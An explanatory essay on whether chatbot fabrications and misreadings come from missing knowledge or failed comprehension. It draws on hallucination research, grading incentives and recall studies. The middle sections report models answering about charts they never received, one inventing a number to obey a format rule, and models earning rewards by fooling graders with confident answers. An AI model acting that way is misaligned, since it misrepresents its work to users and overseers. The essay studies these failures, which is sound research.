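# Fabricated facts and misreadings by chatbots on unfamiliar texts: a limit of knowledge or of comprehension?

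## What is the difference between inventing a fact and misreading a text?

A large language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, mainly by having it predict the next word. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Everything the model has learned about the world, from capital cities to the plot of *Hamlet*, is stored in these weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. The weights stay fixed after training unless the developer trains the model further.

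The other source of an answer is the context, which is the text the model receives with the question, including earlier messages, uploaded documents and search results. It can be as long as several novels. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a limit of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each current Claude model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* takes 1,050,000.

A fabrication is a statement presented as fact that neither the supplied text nor the world supports, such as a plot that no one wrote or a nonexistent court case. A misreading is a statement that the supplied text contradicts or does not support, even though the model had the text. Some errors fit both definitions. If a model has a whole novel in its context and gives the heroine a sister whom the author never mentions, the claim is a fabrication because nothing supports it and a misreading because the model had the text.

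Both errors are usually called hallucination, but the term is too broad. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that researchers use it for factual errors, unfaithful summaries, faulty reasoning and even answers that openly admit doubt. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored papers on hallucination. For 19 of them, the top-ranked question was whether a model lacks a fact or has it and misapplies it.

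There is some evidence that the weights and the context produce errors through different machinery. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares pairs of small research models from an older generation, matched for size and training data. One model in each pair has attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw directly on earlier words in its context, and the other does without it. The models without attention failed just as often to recall facts from their weights, but they took over fewer misleading claims from their context. (That isn't quite misreading. A model that repeats a false claim from its context may have read the claim perfectly well.)

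### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Anthropic gives June 2026 for its current models, and OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. The cutoff is less exact than a single date suggests, and Anthropic gives two dates for each model, one for reliable knowledge and one for training data.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tests a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events and looks for sudden drops in their scores. The scores of Grok-4, a 2025 model from xAI, stayed up until late 2024 and then dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, dropped twice. On a scale of 0 to 2, its average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable, as Grok-4's answer was November 2023, about a year too early. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan et al., 2026) uses 9,000 multiple-choice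 questions on financial facts and fits a curve with a gradual decline from high to low accuracy. How precisely it can date the end of the decline varies by model.

A model's training data can include information from after its stated cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a developer's cutoff may refer only to the main round of training, while user feedback from later months adds a little information about more recent events. The real cutoff can therefore be up to a few months later than the stated one. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data, explains that even a recent crawl of the web contains outdated pages, so a model can also give outdated information on a topic from well before its cutoff.

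### Texts the model has not seen, and texts it has barely seen

An unseen text is one that was absent from the model's training data. It may be unpublished, like a private manuscript or a firm's internal report. It may be newer than the training cutoff, though a novel published a week after the stated date, following months of advance reviews, makes a poor test because the model may have been trained on the reviews. An experimenter may also write a story or a system of rules for the purpose, which gives the most control but perhaps the least resemblance to what people really upload.

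An experimenter may also alter a familiar text, for example by changing a date in an encyclopedia article. Altered texts need separate handling because the model has knowledge of the original stored in its parameters, and that knowledge contradicts the altered version. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

An obscure novel from 1954 may well have appeared once or twice in the training data, so a wrong answer about it doesn't show that it was missing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such errors. It derives a lower bound for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from a pattern. Straight after the main round of training, a model's error rate on these facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of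 birthdays wrong. The names and incidents in a little-read novel look arbitrary in the same way.

Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* groups "rare, recent, or niche" subjects as ones where a model's knowledge is limited. That is sensible advice for users deciding when to check an answer, but it doesn't help find the cause of an error. A rare text may have slightly affected the model's weights, while a text from after the training cutoff should not have affected them at all.

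### Intrinsic and extrinsic, faithful and factual

Research papers mostly describe these errors with two other pairs of terms. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of both in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. For 500 BBC articles, they had people check one-sentence summaries written by four systems of the time and by the BBC's own journalists. The first pair divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in the article, and extrinsic ones, which add material that a reader could not infer from it. The second pair is faithfulness, which means agreement with the supplied text whether or not that text is true, and factuality, which means agreement with the world.

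Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. Those systems and figures are long out of date, but the definitions are still used, and one kind of case remains awkward. One system's summary dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct, although the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues called this a factual hallucination and were inclined to accept such additions when they improved the summary.

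A chatbot often has no article to be faithful to, so *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines an intrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the context and an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data. Its example of an extrinsic hallucination is a chatbot's description of the unique collections at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. The paper treats factuality separately. If, after Paris 2024, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is wrong, but *HalluLens* does not call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

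So "extrinsic" now has two meanings. The unsupported but correct "2016" is extrinsic when judged against the article, but not when judged against training data that included the election. Fabrication here includes false extrinsic hallucinations of either kind. Misreading is close to intrinsic hallucination and to unfaithfulness.

An intrinsic error can still be a true statement about the world. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) give a simple example in *The Map of Misbelief*, in which a passage in the context gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but contradicts the passage, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. An answer of 2001 would have been faithful to the passage but wrong. Hajji and colleagues count this against the distinction between faithfulness and factuality, which they say treats any true answer as faithful. That criticism seems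 fair when the terms are used loosely, but it doesn't seem to apply to the definitions, since Maynez and colleagues separated faithfulness and factuality from the start.

Whether to judge an answer against the text or against the world depends on what the person asking wanted. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a chatbot whose context says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the chatbot replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination, though someone who studies general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

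A novel is the source of truth about its own plot. If the model has the complete, unaltered book, a factual answer about the plot is therefore the same as a faithful one. The two can differ if the text has been altered or if the question is about the real world outside the story.

### One novel, asked about twice

In an invented example, *The Salt Ledger*, a novel about a family of ferrymen, comes out in December 2026, after the cutoff of every model mentioned so far, and no draft of it has ever been online. In chapter 3 the narrator, Ines, tells a magistrate that her brother Tomas burned the family's account book. In chapter 19 a harbour log shows that Tomas was at sea that night, and a doctor mentions in passing the old burns on Ines's hands. No sentence in the book names the culprit, so a reader has to compare the two chapters to conclude that Ines lied.

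Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the ferry in a novel is called and who burned the account book, without supplying the novel. The chatbot answers that the ferry is the *Marguerite* and that an uncle burned the book to hide his gambling debts. Both answers are fabrications, because the ferry is the *Petrel* and the novel has no uncle. The same person then uploads the novel and asks again. This time the chatbot gets the *Petrel* right but says Tomas burned the book. This is a misreading, because the uploaded text includes a harbour log that rules Tomas out.

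If knowledge is the limit, supplying the book should remove the error, because the context then contains everything needed to answer. The ferry example fits this prediction, but the Tomas example does not. If comprehension is the limit, errors should persist even with the book supplied and become more common as passages get harder. They should be rare when a single sentence contains the answer and common when the reader must combine information from distant chapters or recognize that someone is lying.

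Two questions about one novel prove nothing. An experimenter needs many, and needs to rate their difficulty before looking at the model's answers, or else "difficult" will just come to mean "the ones it got wrong". The round without the book can't show whether the model lacks knowledge or comprehension, since a superb reader who had never seen *The Salt Ledger* would do no better on it. Both may contribute to the errors. If uploading the book removes nine errors in ten, missing knowledge accounts for most of them, and poor comprehension accounts for at most the remaining tenth. It may account for less, because a model that never located the harbour log would also blame Tomas, and telling such cases apart takes further tests.

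There are two more possible explanations for the errors a model makes without the text. One is failed recall, in which the model has encoded a fact, meaning that the fact is stored in its weights, but cannot produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first working through intermediate steps.

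Failed recall can't explain the gambling uncle, because the weights held nothing about *The Salt Ledger*. It could explain a similar answer about the 1954 novel. Uploading that novel would correct the error whether the model had failed to recall the fact or had never learned it, so the correction wouldn't show which had happened. Rewording the question or allowing more time for reasoning may help distinguish the two, because either can correct a recall error without adding information.

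The remaining explanation is that the model answers even when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the score. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. On this account, rewarding a model for declining to answer or admitting ignorance should replace the answer about the uncle with "I don't know", without giving the model any more information about the novel.

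How much a model knows and how readily it declines to answer can change separately. Anthropic (2026) asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects, with no means of looking anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones, so it declined less often. Still, missing knowledge and guessing can both explain the same wrong answer. A model that lacks a fact can get it right only by luck, and the habit of guessing explains why it answers anyway.

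## Why does a chatbot describe a text it has never seen?

A chatbot can write a plausible summary of a text it has never seen, using only the title, the wording of the question and its general knowledge of similar texts.

*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an example from April 2026, when Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a 2018 paper on poetry and environmental change that Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, and also gave the wrong year. The study was a qualitative analysis of poems from workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol. It did not look at memory, and the figure of 27% appears nowhere in it. Illingworth noticed only because of having co-written the paper. It is unclear from the account whether Claude had the paper's text. If it did, the 27% was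 a misreading as well as a fabrication.

The result is more mixed with a famous novel, because the model has some knowledge of it. An instructor at the University of British Columbia asked the free version of ChatGPT ten questions about Roberto Bolaño's *The Savage Detectives* and discussed the answers in *The Savage Detectives VI*. The chatbot did well on themes, and the instructor thought some of its interpretations would have been among the better contributions in class. It did badly on incidents, and got worse as the questions became more detailed. It included the character García Madero in a visit that he does not make. It described the novel as "oblique" about where in Africa another character, Belano, ends up, although the book clearly places him in both Angola and Liberia. It also placed the last sighting of a third character, Lima, in Europe rather than Mexico. When corrected, it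 politely conceded the errors and made further mistakes.

The instructor's wife had earlier asked ChatGPT about a minor character in the same book, with similar results. When she finally asked if it had the book, it replied that it did not have access to the full text. That reply is weak evidence, since a chatbot cannot inspect its own training data. The instructor concluded that ChatGPT gets its interpretations from published criticism. The pattern of errors fits this, because critics often discuss the novel's themes and seldom mention who went along on a particular visit. But the pattern would probably be much the same if the novel had been in the training data, since a model retains frequently repeated material better than details that appear only once.

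Failed uploads are a third case. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Claude and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), lists several ways an upload can fail. A scanned PDF may contain no readable text, a link may lead to a login page, or the software may cut off a long file. In each case, the model may get no error message, only a request to summarise "the attached report". The essay gives no figure for how often this happens, but OpenAI has measured something close to it.

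### Questions about images that are not there

CharXiv is a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI removed all the images, put the questions to two of its 2025 models and counted the deceptive responses. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for its successor, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. In a related test, where the models had to answer questions with a broken web browsing tool, the rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5.

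OpenAI uses "deception" for any reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intended to mislead. An answer about a missing chart counts because it implies that the model looked at the chart.

OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, giving the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with something essential removed, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not do them. This probably accounts for much of the improvement over o3, though the two models differ in other ways too. The training was also very similar to the test. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, GPT-5 declined only 53%, against 44% for o3.

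The improvement did not fully carry over to the next models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to answer questions about missing images. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer, such as an instruction to output only an integer. Replying "there is no image" would break such a rule, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the rule and make up a number.

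The difference between 87% and 9% reflects how readily each model answered without the charts. Missing knowledge can't explain it because both models lacked the charts, and poor comprehension can't because neither had anything to misread.

### Why next-word training leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offer the best-known theory of why models answer anyway. The theory has two parts, one for each stage of training. The first stage is pretraining, the main round of next-word prediction, and they prove that it leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true.

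The proof connects writing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random. The task is to sort the true from the false. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly is its misclassification rate, and the theorem is:

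error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

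The sorter can make two kinds of mistake, and each is linked to errors in the model's writing. It may accept a false statement because the model gives it a probability above the threshold. The model then writes that statement at least twice as often as it turns up in the pile. The sorter may also reject a true statement because its probability is too low. In a calibrated model, the share of output below the threshold is about the same as the share of real text below it. Valid statements can make up only a little of the model's low-probability output, so the rest must be false.

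Suppose, for example, that someone's birthday never appears in the training data and the model has to name a date. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Since 364 dates are wrong, the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls just below it. The sorter therefore correctly rejects all the false dates but also rejects the true one. True statements make up half the pile, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, also about 99.7% of the time.

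The name of the ferry in *The Salt Ledger* is a fact of this kind for a model without access to the book. Nothing in the training data points to *Petrel* over any other name, so a model that must give a name will almost certainly be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues use the facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how many facts are missing from it, which no one can count directly. They do not claim that a model forgets every fact that appears only once. Their method comes from Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a sample have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next item will be new is about 20%. The theory's minimum error rate for birthdays comes from this estimate. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which lower the guarantee for birthdays from 20% to about 19% with a billion training examples, and to less than 8% with a million.

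The theory also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The word was in the question, so this was a misreading. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes them bad at counting letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

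Fabrication is still not inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never fabricates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict ordinary text very poorly. The theorem only rules out a model that is both well calibrated, in the sense of a small δ, and free of such errors.

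### Why developers end up with models that guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to act as an assistant, and at that point they could teach it to decline to answer. According to the second part of the theory, they have not done so thoroughly because tests usually mark answers only as right or wrong. Under that marking, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, and declining scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model does better to decline. More generally, with a penalty of L points, guessing scores better than declining on average only if the chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

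Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models from 2025 and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns of the table below show their figures with the different penalties applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 |
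| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 |

Under the usual marking, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the newer model scores far higher, but both still score below a program that declines every question, which would get 0.

To remedy this, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose printing the marking scheme in the question. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first applying a 1-point penalty for wrong answers without disclosing it, then stating it in the question. Stating the penalty gave the models a reason to hold back but no new facts. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro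 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved less.

They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under the usual marking, this made every model look worse. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% because the safeguard discarded some right answers as well as wrong ones. When the question included the marking scheme, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. It also raised every score when there was no penalty, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the usual tests would have rejected the safeguard.

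### Where the theory is weak

Even when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models in the experiment scored below zero without the safeguard because they guessed too often. Presumably they overestimated their chances of being right. Changing how a test is marked will not correct that unless developers also train their models on the new marking.

The link from tests to guessing is also indirect. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary of the theory that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but influence which methods developers adopt and which models they release. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same model under both kinds of marking for its whole development. The incentive also cannot be overwhelming, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy. The GPT-5 system card describes a more direct route.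 During reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards good answers, a model can earn a reward by fooling a fallible grader with a confident answer.

Invented references are a problem for the first part of the theory. Published papers are mentioned many times, on home pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Models should then rarely get them wrong, yet invented references have been among the most notorious fabrications. Kalai and colleagues reply, correctly, that this does not contradict a lower bound, which allows any amount of additional error. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does. That may be right, but then facts seen only once do not explain the invented references.

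Another question is what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theory's 2024 forerunner, by Kalai and Vempala, has no notion of truth. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. That definition would count a reader's sound inference that Ines lied in *The Salt Ledger* as a hallucination, because the statement appears nowhere in the book. The 2025 version avoids the problem by letting anyone choose which statements are errors. As a result, it doesn't explain how a good inference differs from a fabrication, which matters a great deal for questions about a novel.

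### A signal for familiar names

The theory predicts errors without using information about the model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They broke it down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a well-known name. They then traced which features strengthen or weaken which others.

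One group of features makes the model reply that it can't answer. These features are on by default when a user asks a question, but a familiar name activates another group, which switches them off. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features switched off and the model answered basketball. When it was asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, they stayed on and the model declined to answer. The researchers then artificially activated the features for familiar names while the model was processing the question about Batkin, and it answered that he plays chess.

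This suggests how a fabrication can arise without outside interference. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. They think the name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default reply, although the model had no correct title to give instead.

*Do I Know This Entity?*, by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, had reported something similar a few months earlier in Google's Gemma 2 models, also from 2024. The researchers located internal signals for known and unknown films, songs, cities and athletes. By strengthening one signal or the other, they could make a model refuse questions about real examples or invent facts about unknown ones. The effect is therefore not limited to Claude, but both experiments used small models now more than two years old. Larger models that reason at length before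 answering may have other ways to check themselves.

If the same mechanism operates in ChatGPT, it would explain the answers about *The Savage Detectives*. The title and main characters are famous, so recognising them would suppress the default refusal, whether or not the model knows who went on a particular visit. The model should refuse more often when asked about an unpublished manuscript with an unknown title. The mechanism explains the answers about the missing charts less well, because there was often no name to recognise.

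### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals.

Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Strong models clearly do not all have to guess to the same degree.

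The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model with 80 right answers out of 100, 10 wrong ones and 10 refusals has a rate of 50%. One with 20 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 60 refusals has a rate of 25%, although it made twice as many errors. In the spring 2026 results, GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions it did not get right, so it was wrong on about 37% of all the questions and gave roughly 0.65 false answers for every correct one. The website Live in the Future divided 86 by 57 and mistakenly concluded that it gave about 1.5.

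On those figures, OpenAI's rate has fallen since the spring from 86% to 59%, while Anthropic's has risen from 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 50% for Opus 5.5. A wrong answer may also come from a false fact the model learned in training, or from a failure to recall a correct one, rather than from an ordinary guess.

### When the document does not contain the answer

A person who uploads a contract and asks for the termination fee may not know that the contract has none. The model has a text this time, but the answer isn't in it. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, included this situation in a test of 14 models. They wrote short documents on finance, law, medicine, news and technology, replaced one value in each with "[REDACTED]", and asked the models for that value. For 259 of the documents, they also asked the same question with the value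 restored.

The models declined or hedged on 96.6% of the questions when the value was missing and answered 99.2% correctly once it was restored. They got both versions right in 95.8% of the pairs, so they were not just refusing everything. A missing value does not reliably lead to fabrication, at least in a short document where the gap is this obvious.

A "[REDACTED]" marker is a strong sign that a value is gone. A real contract without a termination fee has no such marker, so the model has to read the whole contract to conclude that the fee isn't there. The researchers also excluded responses where the model had reasoned before answering, although many people now use models with reasoning switched on.

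The same 14 models did much worse when Şenol and colleagues gave them no document and asked about invented people, places and works, events after their cutoffs, and obscure facts. Over all 3,000 questions, including those with redacted documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 held back on 86% and GPT-5.4-mini on only 28%. These rates are probably too low, because in a sample of responses that two people labelled by hand, the automatic scoring had put the rate about 14 percentage points too low. GPT-5.4-mini's trouble was not an inability to report what a short text contains, since it had answered all 259 questions correctly when the value was in the document.

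How well a model avoided making things up about invented people, places and works did not predict how well it did so with redacted documents. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth of the 14 models on the invented subjects and first on the redacted documents, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first on the invented subjects and eleventh on the documents. With only 14 models, the true relationship could still be moderately strong in either direction. Even so, someone choosing a chatbot to answer questions about a company's files would do better to test it on files with missing information than to rely on its record of refusing to describe books that don't exist.

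## When a fact comes out wrong, was it missing from the model?

A "limit of knowledge" can mean that the model never stored a fact, or that it stored the fact but cannot recall it. Either could explain why ChatGPT described a visit that García Madero does not make in *The Savage Detectives*. The difference matters in practice because only a fact that the model never stored has to be supplied from outside the model.

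### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, built a test called WikiProfile to separate the two failures. They had a Gemini model pick out facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages and write questions about them. They discarded any fact whose questions had more than one answer, which left 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

One of the facts is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded it. In one, the model must continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. In the other, the same passage ends with a question asking for the bassist. Both recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared during training, which should make a stored fact as easy as possible to produce.

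Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two "direct" questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday wording. Two "reverse" questions name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times. The grade for a question q leaves out answers that were too vague to mark:

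g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

If E is the set of two encoding questions about a fact and Q is the set of four recall questions, the definitions are:

- The model **encodes** the fact if ∃ q ∈ E such that g(q) > 0.5. It has to be right more than half the time on at least one of the two encoding questions.
- The model **knows** the fact if ∀ q ∈ Q, g(q) > 0.5. It has to be right more than half the time on every one of the four recall questions.

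Calderon and colleagues tested encoding only with reasoning switched off, because a model that reasons might work out an answer it had never stored. They tested recall with reasoning both off and on. Each fact falls into one of five profiles based on the results. In the table, "completes the passage" means passing at least one encoding question, and the percentages are shares of all the facts.

| Profile | What the model does with the Paterson fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
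|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers all four questions without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with reasoning | Completes the passage but needs reasoning to answer all four | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage but misses at least one of the four even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Cannot complete the passage and misses at least one of the four | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
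| Inference without encoding | Cannot complete the passage but answers all four with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The strongest of the 13 models encoded nearly all the facts but could not produce 11 to 12% of them even with reasoning. Size helped much more with encoding than with recall. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

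The definitions produce some of the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage. It would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time, but all of four questions only 66% of the time. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, and a fairer comparison still leaves a gap. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed at least one for about one encoded fact in six, even though these questions ran in the same direction as the article.

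A more serious limit is that every fact comes from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training data. The high encoding rates are therefore not evidence about texts absent from training. Even the little-read novel from 1954 is a harder case than Wikipedia, and nobody can assume a model has stored nearly all of its incidents.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Gemini 3 Pro's trouble with rare facts was mostly in recalling them, although researchers used to take errors on such facts as a sign that a model had not encoded them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The model encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference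 of 21 points. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, though, and even the "rare" facts are about subjects that have a Wikipedia page.

Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on the direction of the question. A model may know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club when asked about Oasis, yet fail to name the band when asked which famous one played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, 9 percentage points lower than for the direct questions.

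In multiple-choice form, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. If training had stored the link in only one direction, the reverse questions should have been harder in this form too. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the link and could recognise the right answer without being able to produce it.

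Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows, however, because it can sometimes find the right option by elimination. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a vocabulary test in which models chose the word that matched a definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, the models chose the replacement 28 to 41% of the time. They chose the right word far more often when it was there, so elimination does not explain all their correct answers, but it could explain some of their success on reverse questions.

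### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

In the models trained to reason, switching reasoning on recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, even though naming a bassist, for example, requires no step-by-step reasoning. It recovered less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference is what one would expect if reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. The gains were also largest where recall was weakest. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

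In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found two reasons why reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, recall facts. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with this filler. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching to reasoning mode. Accuracy fell again when the filler was very long, and filler never matched real reasoning.

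The second reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. When the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, it gave the wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the list of earlier kings, without the statement that answered the question, and it again answered correctly. When given filler text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

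The weakness of this method is that the model may invent the related facts too. Final answers were right 41.4% of the time when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to both false steps and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. If a model has never seen a novel, it has no related facts about the plot to recall, so any it listed would be fabrications or lucky guesses.

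By default, models also don't make the best use of reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. The instruction helped them recall facts, though such models don't need it for mathematics or coding. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall. A wrong answer can therefore be a recall failure even if the model reasoned first.

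### Giving the model the start of the answer

People who have a name on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear the first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a similar hint on 16 open models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They excluded one-token answers, which the hint would have given away. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For all but the three weakest models, the share was 40 to 50%, regardless of size. A random first token made the answers worse.

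Such a correction doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Anyone told that a bassist's first name is Bobby has fewer names to choose from and might guess correctly. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with incorrect ones of the same kind to which the models had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, which suggests they had some stored link to the answer. Most of the errors the hint corrected also disappeared when the models reasoned without it.

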